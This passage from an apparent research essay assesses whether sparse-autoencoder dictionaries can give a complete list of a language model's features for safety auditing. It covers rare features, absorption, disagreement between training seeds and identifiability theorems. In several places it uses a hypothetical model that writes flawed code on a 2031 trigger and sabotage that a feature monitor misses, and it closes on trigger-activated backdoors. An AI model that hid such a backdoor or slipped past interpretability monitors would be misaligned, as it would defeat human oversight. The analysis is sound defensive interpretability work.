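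An exact match with the original's output is therefore weak evidence that a graph is complete. The error nodes guarantee the match for that prompt, however much of the computation they hide. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing a latent and checking whether later latents and the output responded as predicted. The responses were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. They also pruned the graphs to make them readable, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The gaps in a finished graph therefore come partly from the dictionary and partly from pruning.

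Researchers may be able to trace some of the reconstruction error to earlier parts of a network. Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of Gemma to predict the error at layer 20, and could explain between 6 and 10 per cent of the total. An auditor using this method would still be unable to explain most of the error.

### Attempts to reduce the error

By 2026 researchers had several ways to improve on the SAEs used in these results. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes designs that fix the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so that a complicated passage can use more of them than a simple one. These designs rebuild activations better than those that fix the number for each input. Other designs model curved shapes or groups of directions instead of single directions, which could reduce the error if curvature causes some of it. Another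 approach improves the encoder, because applying one quick formula to every input often misses the best latent values for a particular input.

Delisle and Tan's method of setting aside a dominant direction helped in models where a few extreme values had distorted training, so its success is weak evidence about the floor that Engels and colleagues found. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin makes the more radical argument that networks store both features and information about how they combine. He trains a model of both together to reduce the errors that ordinary SAEs make.

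Reducing the error can also make the list of features worse. The simplest way to rebuild activations more accurately is to allow more active latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 known features in which a standard SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of them with 20 active latents but only 23.4 per cent with 50. With too many active latents, an SAE can rebuild an activation from mixtures of features, so training does less to make it learn each one separately. If a method decomposed a model's weights and left no reconstruction error, researchers would still have to show that the model uses the parts it found.

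## How rare a feature can be and still be found

Features missing from the dictionary account for only a small part of an SAE's reconstruction error. In the Gemma layer that Engels and colleagues studied, their fitted curve implies that missing features account for 3.3 per cent of the variance when the dictionary has a million latents. But each rare feature adds so little variance that millions of them could make up that 3.3 per cent. Their number matters more to an auditor than their variance, because even a feature active once in a billion tokens may belong to a harmful mechanism.

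### Why training neglects rare features

If a feature is active on one token in a million, and when active contributes as much squared length as a whole typical activation, it adds about a millionth of the variance. A dictionary could miss a thousand such features and still explain 99.9 per cent of the variance. An activation normally contains many features at once, so a rare feature adds even less. If a hundred features share the squared length equally, a dictionary could miss 100,000 rare features and still explain the same share.

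Rarity alone does not make a feature useless to the SAE. Suppose that a feature has strength s when present, and that a latent points exactly along it. Without the latent, each token containing the feature adds s² to the loss. With it, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest when the latent's value z is s − λ/2. If the feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, the latent's average saving is

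p × (s − λ/2)²

This is positive however small p is, as long as s is greater than λ/2. An SAE with spare latents and unlimited training data could therefore learn the feature eventually. Real SAEs have a limited number of latents, and training tends to assign them to the features that reduce the loss most. Their training data is also limited. In 500 million tokens, a one-in-a-million feature appears about 500 times, while a one-in-a-billion feature probably doesn't appear at all.

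### The boroughs of London

*Scaling Monosemanticity* includes a study of how many known concepts have their own latent. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it. A human rater then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The explanation "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would have failed, but with "especially" in place of "such as" it would just have passed.

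The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas. Yet in their largest dictionary, of 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. London boroughs have hundreds of thousands of inhabitants, so the missing ones were not obscure.

To find out what decides whether a concept gets a latent, the researchers chose 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements whose names occurred frequently almost always had a latent, while those whose names were rare did not. In all four categories, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

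The relation was surprisingly regular. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below

1 / (number of live latents)

A latent is live if it ever becomes active. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live latents, and it had an even chance of containing a feature mentioned a little less than once per 12 million tokens. When the researchers adjusted for the number of live latents, the curves relating a feature's frequency to its chance of being found nearly coincided for all three dictionaries.

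The relation is less exact than it looks. Counting names produces false matches, such as the verb "lead" for the metal, although the researchers tried to choose unambiguous words. They also classed a latent as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that responded only to a concept mentioned once in 20 million tokens would have about a 60 per cent chance of being classed as dead, so the live count may leave out some latents that respond to very rare concepts.

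### What a concept 100 times rarer would take

If the relation continues to hold, finding a concept 100 times rarer than the largest dictionary's threshold would take 100 times as many live latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that training data must grow in the same proportion, assuming each feature must appear a fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it. The compute required is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so it would grow 10,000-fold, the square of the increase in rarity.

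| One mention in | Live latents for an even chance | Training data | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million tokens | 12 million | 1 | 1 |
| 120 million tokens | 120 million | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1.2 billion tokens | 1.2 billion | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the three dictionaries, which had only about 1 million to 12 million live latents. It also assumes that the proportion of dead latents stays the same, although that proportion rose from 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary to 65 per cent in the largest. Even at 65 per cent, a dictionary would need about 3.4 billion latents for 1.2 billion to be live, and that would give only an even chance of finding each such concept in one layer. Better training could reduce the proportion of dead latents, as the researchers expected.

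A concept this rare would still come up more than 800 times a day in a widely used model that processes a trillion tokens daily, the volume used earlier to illustrate the rule of three.

The Anthropic researchers thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains. They expected that finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. One possibility they raised is a mixture of experts, in which only part of a huge dictionary runs on each input.

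### Counting coffee shops

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah estimated that Claude has at least 100 times as many features as a 13-million-feature SAE had found, which would mean more than 1.3 billion. He assumed that Claude can discuss at least a hundred businesses, streets, parks and other things in each San Francisco neighbourhood. He made a similar argument about people. Claude knew who he was, but the SAE was far from having a "Chris Olah" feature. Claude might also have features for individual passages it had memorised, which could be numerous and extremely rare.

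Olah's figure is close to the 1.2 billion in the table, but this doesn't confirm it, because both numbers come from multiplying similar dictionary sizes by 100. His estimate also assumes that a model needs a separate feature for each thing it has learned about. A model might instead represent a small coffee shop through features for coffee shops, the neighbourhood and the words in the name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify. If models mostly work this way, the full list of features is much shorter than Olah estimated.

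Even with a shorter list, the auditor would have to recognise the coffee shop from a combination of active latents, because it would not appear in any single label. The auditor would have the same difficulty with the mechanism that writes flawed code in 2031.

General features could make some rare dangers easier to find. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded both to discussions of security vulnerabilities and to code that contained them. The researchers also found latents that responded to images, although they had trained the SAE only on text. They hoped that if an SAE's training text discussed a danger in the abstract, its latents would also respond to specific instances. The text might include many fictional betrayals, for example, even if a model hardly ever betrays anyone. They called both observations very preliminary, and neither shows that a general latent responds to every instance.

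Olah thought that the vast majority of features might be rare, and that rare features might be less important because they are uncommon. Treating them as less important is reasonable for someone trying to explain most of what a model does, but not for an auditor.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody has a full list of Claude's features to check a dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by creating their own features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. The features' frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there were roughly as many features between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 1,000 and one in 100.

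With this spread, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1 per cent.

The researchers gave each SAE ideal settings, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. TopK still recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common. The Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

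These dictionaries had enough latents for every feature, so a lack of latents cannot explain the result. Rarity cannot fully explain it either. In a second version of the test, every feature appeared in one activation out of 160. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, while the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent within about 37 degrees of the true direction for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

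Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each activation. The other designs are more flexible, which leaves more room for reconstructions that don't use the true features. TopK gives the clearest measure of the effect of unequal frequencies because the other designs already failed without them. With unequal frequencies, TopK's recovery fell from 99.9 to 43 per cent.

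### How far the test applies to real models

The invented features occurred independently, whereas real ones are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with more structured correlations, and TopK again came closest to the true features. The average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on the number of active latents, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the others. TopK also had the best reconstruction scores on this benchmark, so those scores were sometimes informative.

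In another respect, the original test may be harder than reality, because its active features are more crowded. It has about 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, while the SAEs in the same researchers' experiments on Gemma-2-2B had between 80 and 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or at most one for every seven. When more features share the same space, they interfere more, and it is harder to tell which are present. TopK's results suggest that this mattered, because TopK explained no more of the variance than its rivals did, even though the most common 43 per cent of features account for nearly 99 per cent of the activity.

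TopK's advantage may not extend to real models. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma whose directions had to stay close to random starting points, so the directions had almost no chance of aligning with particular features. One constrained SAE explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the normal version. Labels for another's latents predicted their activity with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the normal version. Constrained versions of TopK also remained competitive with the normal one, and the researchers concluded that TopK's lead in the synthetic test was an artefact of the simplified set-up.

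The recovery rates of 7 to 9 per cent and 43 per cent are therefore poor estimates of how much of a real model a dictionary covers. The evidence that dictionaries tend to find common features first is stronger, because the study of cities, elements, animals and foods also found this in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Features that absorb many latents

A feature manifold is a feature whose possible values form a curve or surface in several dimensions, such as the circle that represents the days of the week. It can use more than the one latent per feature assumed so far. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* whether manifolds might take up latents that could otherwise go to rare features.

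They treat training as a problem of dividing up a fixed number of latents. Feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it with nᵢ latents. The SAE then has to minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where all the n's add up to the size of the dictionary, N. This assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features are perpendicular. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features break both assumptions.

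For an ordinary feature with a single direction, the first latent removes most of the loss and a second doesn't reduce it further. If all features were like this, the best dictionary of N latents would have one for each of the N most common features. A larger dictionary would add the next most common ones.

On a curved feature, each extra latent can keep reducing the loss. When the researchers trained SAEs on points around a circle, larger dictionaries divided it into shorter arcs, and the loss continued to fall slightly until there were dozens of latents. Suppose that the loss on a curved feature falls as n^(−β). The next latent then saves about

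p × β × n^(−1−β)

If a curved feature is present on one token in ten, β is 0.05, and the SAE has already assigned 10,000 latents to the feature, one more latent reduces the loss by about 0.0000003. Learning an ordinary feature of the same size reduces the loss by more only if that feature occurs on more than about one token in three million. The SAE would therefore reduce its loss more by giving the curved feature its 10,001st latent than by learning a rarer feature of that size.

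How much this matters in a large dictionary depends on how quickly features become rarer. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−1−α), there are two cases:

- If α is less than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so an ever smaller share of the latents find new features.

In a simulation of the second case, with α at 0.5 and just one curved feature, 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

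Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. They obtained a β of about 0.05 by training SAEs on points from hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, and each sphere could absorb at least 10,000 latents. But the points were all the same distance from the centre, whereas real features usually vary in strength. When they let the distance vary, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They consider this probably the strongest argument that curved features do not cause the problem in practice.

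If thousands of latents were covering one surface, many would point in almost the same direction. The researchers found little sign of this in SAEs for Gemma. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents that were nearly parallel to a neighbour, but in the one they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead. Near-parallel latents were more common in an SAE for the vision model InceptionV1, though some could be duplicates.

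The estimates of α are less certain. The researchers ranked Gemma latents by how often they were active and found that frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 from these slopes. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case, at least over the ranks measured. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

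The results for Claude 3 Sonnet don't show which case applies. Under the formulas, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as N^(−1−α) in the harmless case and as N^(−1−β) in the harmful one. The observed frequency fell roughly as 1/N, which fits the first case if α is near zero and the second if β is. The difference matters less to an auditor who wants to reach a particular frequency. Any latents that curved features had absorbed were already among the 12 million live ones, so the extrapolation above accounts for them.

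### Making a rare subject common

Researchers can choose training text in which a rare concept is common, rather than enlarge the dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample of text on a chosen subject and search a large corpus for similar text. They then continue training a general SAE on that text to produce a specialised one.

In their physics experiment, the sample contained only 9,200 tokens. The search expanded it to 13.9 million, which the researchers used to specialise an SAE with 16,384 latents for the model Gemma-2B. For comparison, they trained another copy of the SAE further on the whole corpus. At the same sparsity, the specialised SAE preserved the model's predictions about physics better than this copy did, both on research papers and on physics instructions written in a different format. Searching by meaning worked better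 than searching by keyword. Repeated training on the original sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the instructions.

To see whether the specialised SAE had learned rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent promoted most strongly. The specialised SAE's lists included many more of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of them technical terms. This is indirect evidence, because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* left open whether a concept has to be common in the SAE's training data or in the model's, and this result helps answer that question. The model stayed the same, so changing the SAE's data was enough to change what the SAE learned.

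The researchers also tried Marks's task, in which a classifier has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. They specialised the SAEs on 8 million tokens, which they found using only five sample biographies. After they removed the latents that carried gender information, accuracy for the worst-served group was 88.5 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent using the general SAEs. When they then retrained the classifier, the difference nearly disappeared (89.5 against 89.0 per cent). Gender is not a rare concept in biographies, so the result is better evidence for the benefits of a dictionary suited to its subject than for the ability to find rare features.

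Within a subject, some concepts are still much rarer than others. Muhamed and colleagues therefore replaced the average loss with a tilted loss, which gives extra weight to the worst reconstructions:

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and a single example has a loss of 10. Halving the larger loss lowers the ordinary average by about half a per cent. With t equal to 1, the same change lowers the tilted loss from 3.2 to 1.1. As t grows, the tilted loss approaches the largest loss in the batch, so training concentrates on whatever the SAE reconstructs worst.

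In a very small model, this reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly increased the average error. In the physics experiment, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens the latents promoted, and descriptions of the latents predicted their activity better. The latents also became broader, which made them less useful for precise interventions. For monitoring, the researchers suggest first labelling the latents linked to rare concepts, then investigating any text that activates them strongly.

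An auditor can use this approach only after choosing a subject. It suits a search for features related to biological weapons, for which sample text is easy to collect, but an auditor has no sample for a fault that nobody has imagined. Muhamed and colleagues warn that even on a known subject, an unrepresentative sample could make the SAE miss relevant concepts.

### More data, or more varied data

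An auditor who doesn't know where to look can still train the dictionary on more text. Ghosh and colleagues tested how much this helps by varying the amount of new data while keeping the dictionary size and the number of training steps fixed. A one-in-a-million feature would occur about 5 times in their smallest training set (5 million tokens) and about 500 times in their largest.

The BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B described earlier kept changing after reconstruction had levelled off. ReLU SAEs for the same model were more consistent, but with 5 million tokens only 28 per cent of their latents strictly matched the 500-million-token version, rising to 41 per cent with 25 million and 47 per cent with 50 million. Someone who stopped adding data when reconstruction levelled off would therefore stop while the list of latents was still changing a great deal.

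Looser matches appeared much sooner. With 5 million tokens, two thirds of the BatchTopK latents already had an identifiable counterpart in the 500-million-token dictionary. But a counterpart did not always have the same meaning. In one moderately similar pair from the ReLU SAEs, the first latent responded to medical terms and the second to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues did not sort the latents by frequency, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rare features.

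They also tried choosing more varied data. Their method repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already selected, which should favour unusual inputs without anyone naming a subject. The resulting latents had better descriptions than those from random samples in 79 per cent of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. The method tended to pick long activations. At the smallest budget on Gemma, they averaged 29 per cent longer than those in the full data.

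A long activation may not contain a rare feature, and a rare feature of ordinary strength may not make an activation stand out. The method is also limited to activations produced by the available text, so it is no better than random sampling at finding a planted trigger that the text doesn't contain.

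## Whether there is one correct list of features

Anyone who says a feature is missing from a dictionary assumes that there is a definite set of features that includes it. If several different lists describe a model equally well, "complete" has no fixed meaning until someone says which kind of list they want.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two claims that people often conflate. The weak claim is that networks represent many features as directions in activation space, and Smith thinks the evidence for it is good. The strong claim is that networks represent everything they compute with in this way. Work on SAEs often adds the assumption that a person can understand what each direction represents on its own. The strong claim and this assumption together form the strong feature hypothesis, which implies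 that a long enough list of features would fully describe the model. Enumerative safety depends on this hypothesis, but the weak claim is enough for an auditor who only wants to find examples of worrying behaviour.

Smith doubts both parts of the hypothesis. What counts as a single concept is unclear, since "dog" could be one feature or a collection of breeds. Some useful variables also have no meaning outside the computation. A program's loop counter has a clear function but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and nobody could label a similar variable in a network by reading the passages on which it was active.

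Smith's more serious objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. He takes this idea, called tacit representation, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, and no part of the program has to contain the reasons. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to reproduce as much as possible, though nothing inside them represents that goal. If a model's deception similarly arose from many small habits, an auditor would find no "deceive" feature to check.

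Smith uses the chess example to show that tacit computation is possible. The example relies on a search that somebody programmed, and he would be fairly surprised to find a literal search in a language model's weights. The argument for listing every feature also covers circuits, so an auditor who read all the circuits would see the tacit mechanism, and the difficulty would be recognising it. Smith's objection is strongest against the simpler plan of checking features one at a time.

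### When a latent has exceptions

Even where a model does represent something explicitly, the number of entries depends on the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three latents in a larger dictionary, one of them for digits. This is called feature splitting, and an auditor can usually cope with it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. An auditor could list these as one entry or two and cover the same words.

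They also found a kind of splitting that is much harder to notice, which they call absorption. It happens when one feature is always accompanied by another, as "the word is *short*" is by "starts with S". Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each is present at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It could instead learn a single latent that points along the sum of the two directions. That sum has length √2, so the latent needs a value of √2, and the penalty is only 1.41λ. Both solutions rebuild the activation exactly, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty, in which the "starts with S" latent stays off whenever the word is "short".

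The SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B did this. Its latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, is active there instead. Its component along the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but it is about five times as strongly active, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. Once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

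An auditor who read the passages that activate latent 6510 would label it "starts with S". When the latent was inactive on "short", the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model was not representing the word's first letter. The same mistake could matter more with a latent for "write flawed code". If that latent stayed inactive on code that used one programming library, and the library's own latent included the flawed-code direction, someone monitoring the first latent would see no activation when the model sabotaged that code, even though both latents were in the dictionary with plausible labels.

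Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where a single latent takes over completely. Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more data did not consistently reduce absorption.

None of this rules out a correct list. Researchers can call latent 6510's inactivity an error only because everyone agrees on which words start with S.

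### Bigger dictionaries and compound latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find canonical units, their term for features that cannot be divided further and that form a unique and complete list. They tested completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer. A latent adds information if it improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, and duplicates something already there if it makes the reconstruction worse.

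Trying every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a shortcut, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with an SAE half its size. One of the novel latents responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22 per cent higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 13 per cent higher.

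A small dictionary can be expected to miss some features. The other latents in the larger dictionaries were harder to reconcile with the idea of canonical units, because some of them resembled several latents in the smaller one at once. To see why this might happen, imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents could instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and would then need only one active at a time. With five properties of ten values each, it would take 50 latents to represent each value separately and 100,000 to represent every combination. The sparsity penalty still favours the combinations, because fewer latents are active at once.

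To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The meta-SAE described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

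However, the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may be more than a mixture of scientist, German and famous person. Some of the parts are also odd, such as the Californian cities that appeared alongside mobile phones and operating systems in the breakdown of the latent for Android. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of SAE gives a canonical list, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

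### The same data with a different random start

If a model had one natural list of features, two SAEs trained in the same way should learn nearly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using two SAEs for the model Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed that set their initial weights differed. The researchers matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both matchings with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For a larger SAE on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

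Results from nine seeds make it unlikely that each SAE learned a different part of one longer list, if every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of turning up in any other SAE. About 1.3 per cent of latents (0.58⁸) would then be missing from all eight others, but Paulo and Belrose found that about 35 per cent were. Some latents must therefore turn up in nearly all the SAEs, while others rarely turn up in more than one.

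The features that never reappear could come from a long tail of rare features, with each SAE finding a few by chance. People can interpret many of them. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, yet the closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.1. But these features could also be products of the seed, in which case there would be no reason to include them in a list.

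Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied these unstable latents in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them also did much less harm to reconstruction and to the model's predictions, which is reassuring only about the model's ordinary behaviour. The harm was smaller even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity.

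Individual unstable latents did not recur, but the region of activation space they covered together did. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that SAEs often use different axes for the same region. Some of the overlap is expected, because by their measure the region has about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the whole space.

### Features that have no preferred direction

SAEs could choose different axes for the same multidimensional feature. For the circle that represents the days of the week, one SAE might learn latents that point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another learns latents that point at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, with at most two latents active. But the closest latents from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the dictionaries share no latents by Paulo and Belrose's test.

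Neither is wrong. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah argues that a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. Each point on the circle gives a direction with a fixed meaning, but none of these directions is privileged, and counting each one as a feature would give infinitely many. Counting the whole circle as one feature resolves the disagreement. Olah suggests that continuity is a sign that a circle is the better unit. For example, if the model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a circle rather than seven separate features.

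### How much agreement is possible

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) think the pessimism about seeds has gone too far, and argue in a position paper that the field should make consistency between training runs a standard measure of an SAE's quality. They score two dictionaries by the average similarity of their latents under the best one-to-one matching. After they tuned each design for consistency, TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. That is an average similarity rather than a share of latents matched, so it cannot be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent. The two papers' findings about designs also conflict, since Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs.

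The overall average hides a large difference between common and rare features. Similarity averaged 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest, and an audit most needs consistency for the rare ones.

Their experiments with invented features also show that SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree even when a correct list exists. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at 0.77, because the spare latents gave each SAE several good ways to represent the same feature. Disagreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that there is no correct list. Agreement doesn't prove that there is one either, because absorption could produce the same error in every SAE.

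### When a dictionary has only one solution

Mathematicians have found conditions under which data that are sums of a few hidden directions determine those directions. The dictionary of directions is then called identifiable, meaning that no other dictionary fits the data as well. Ghosh and colleagues treat identifiability as a separate assumption in their theory of SAE training. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, two SAEs would be certain to agree only if all the best solutions were the same dictionary in a different order.

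One requirement is the spark condition, under which two different combinations of at most k features never produce the same activation. Without it, even someone who knew all the directions could not tell which features were present. With it, a theorem that Song and colleagues adapt guarantees a unique dictionary, up to the order and scale of its entries, provided that reconstruction is exact and the data include a suitable set of examples. For m features, the number of examples in the theorem is

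k × (number of ways to choose k features from m)²

With 16 features and 3 active at a time, 940,800 examples are enough under the theorem. With 16,384 features and 64 active, the number is about 10³⁶³, far more than any collection of text could supply. Fewer examples might also be enough, since the theorem gives a sufficient number rather than a minimum. In the 16-feature case, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97 from only 50,000 examples.

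Results about SAEs also depend on their assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that standard SAEs recover the true features if these are extremely sparse, but not in general. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that its own training method recovers all the true features if the data follow a particular statistical model.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most ambitious defence of a single list in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a well-behaved dictionary, and that every combination of K features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths. They then prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can rebuild all the activations with fewer than K active latents, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active latents for some activations.

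The coloured shapes show why the second assumption matters. No shape is both blue and red, so not every pair of the six features occurs, and the list of nine compounds rebuilds every shape with one active latent instead of two. Many features of real text also exclude or imply one another. Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result for features that imply others, as "short" implies "starts with S". A large enough SAE with the right sparsity will identify when each sufficiently common feature is active, but the features' directions are no longer unique.

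The researchers tested the theory's predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents. The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a large enough SAE, and a latent for text starting with "a" did return. That latent did not disappear when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more active latents. If this holds more widely, much splitting and absorption may come from forcing SAEs to be too sparse.

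This is good evidence that many common features are more than accidents of training, but it doesn't cover rare features, because the theorem guarantees recovery only of features that are common compared with all the omitted features combined. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many features, although simulated SAEs recovered far more than the guarantee. The tests also left out the internal activations of chat models, which auditors usually examine. Chanin and colleagues concluded from their own SAEs for language models that changing the size or sparsity was not enough to eliminate absorption.

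Nobody has shown that language models meet the conditions of the theorems that guarantee a unique dictionary. Some conditions almost certainly fail as stated, since features do not occur in every combination and SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly. A unique dictionary might still exist, but these theorems would not prove it.

### Complete for a purpose

Two lists of a network's features may have little in common and still each be complete for its purpose, as a road map and a geological map of the same country can be. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model built to answer a stated range of questions, including questions about what would happen if someone changed part of the network. An explanation would then be complete if it answered all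 of those questions to within a stated error. Two explanations can pass this test and still give different answers to questions outside the range, so an auditor who is worried about unfamiliar inputs has to include questions about them in the range from the start.

Choosing between two feature lists need not hide anything if both keep all the information. For example, the mechanism that writes flawed code when the year is 2031 (a = 1) and the user wants code (b = 1) has a neuron that computes a + b − 1.5. Another auditor might describe the same activations by the sum u = a + b and the difference v = a − b. The neuron then computes u − 1.5, and either auditor can calculate the other's numbers exactly. Both descriptions include the mechanism, but the second auditor has to work out that u exceeds 1.5 only when both conditions hold. The choice of list therefore affects how easily a person can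 recognise a harmful mechanism, and the argument for listing every feature depends on the assumption that people will recognise one when it is listed.

A list of features can be complete without being the only correct list, but only relative to a kind of unit, which the auditor has to name. For example, an auditor can check whether a list includes every latent in a particular dictionary. But sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lose information, so two of them cannot be translated into each other. If one has a latent for Supreme Court citations and the other has nothing like it, the second may have missed something.

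## Mechanisms that act only on a trigger

Most tools for finding the units an auditor wants to list run the model on sample text. They cannot reveal a mechanism that activates only on a trigger, meaning a rare input pattern, if the sample text doesn't contain that trigger. Such a mechanism is called a backdoor if somebody planted it, but it could also arise by accident in ordinary training.

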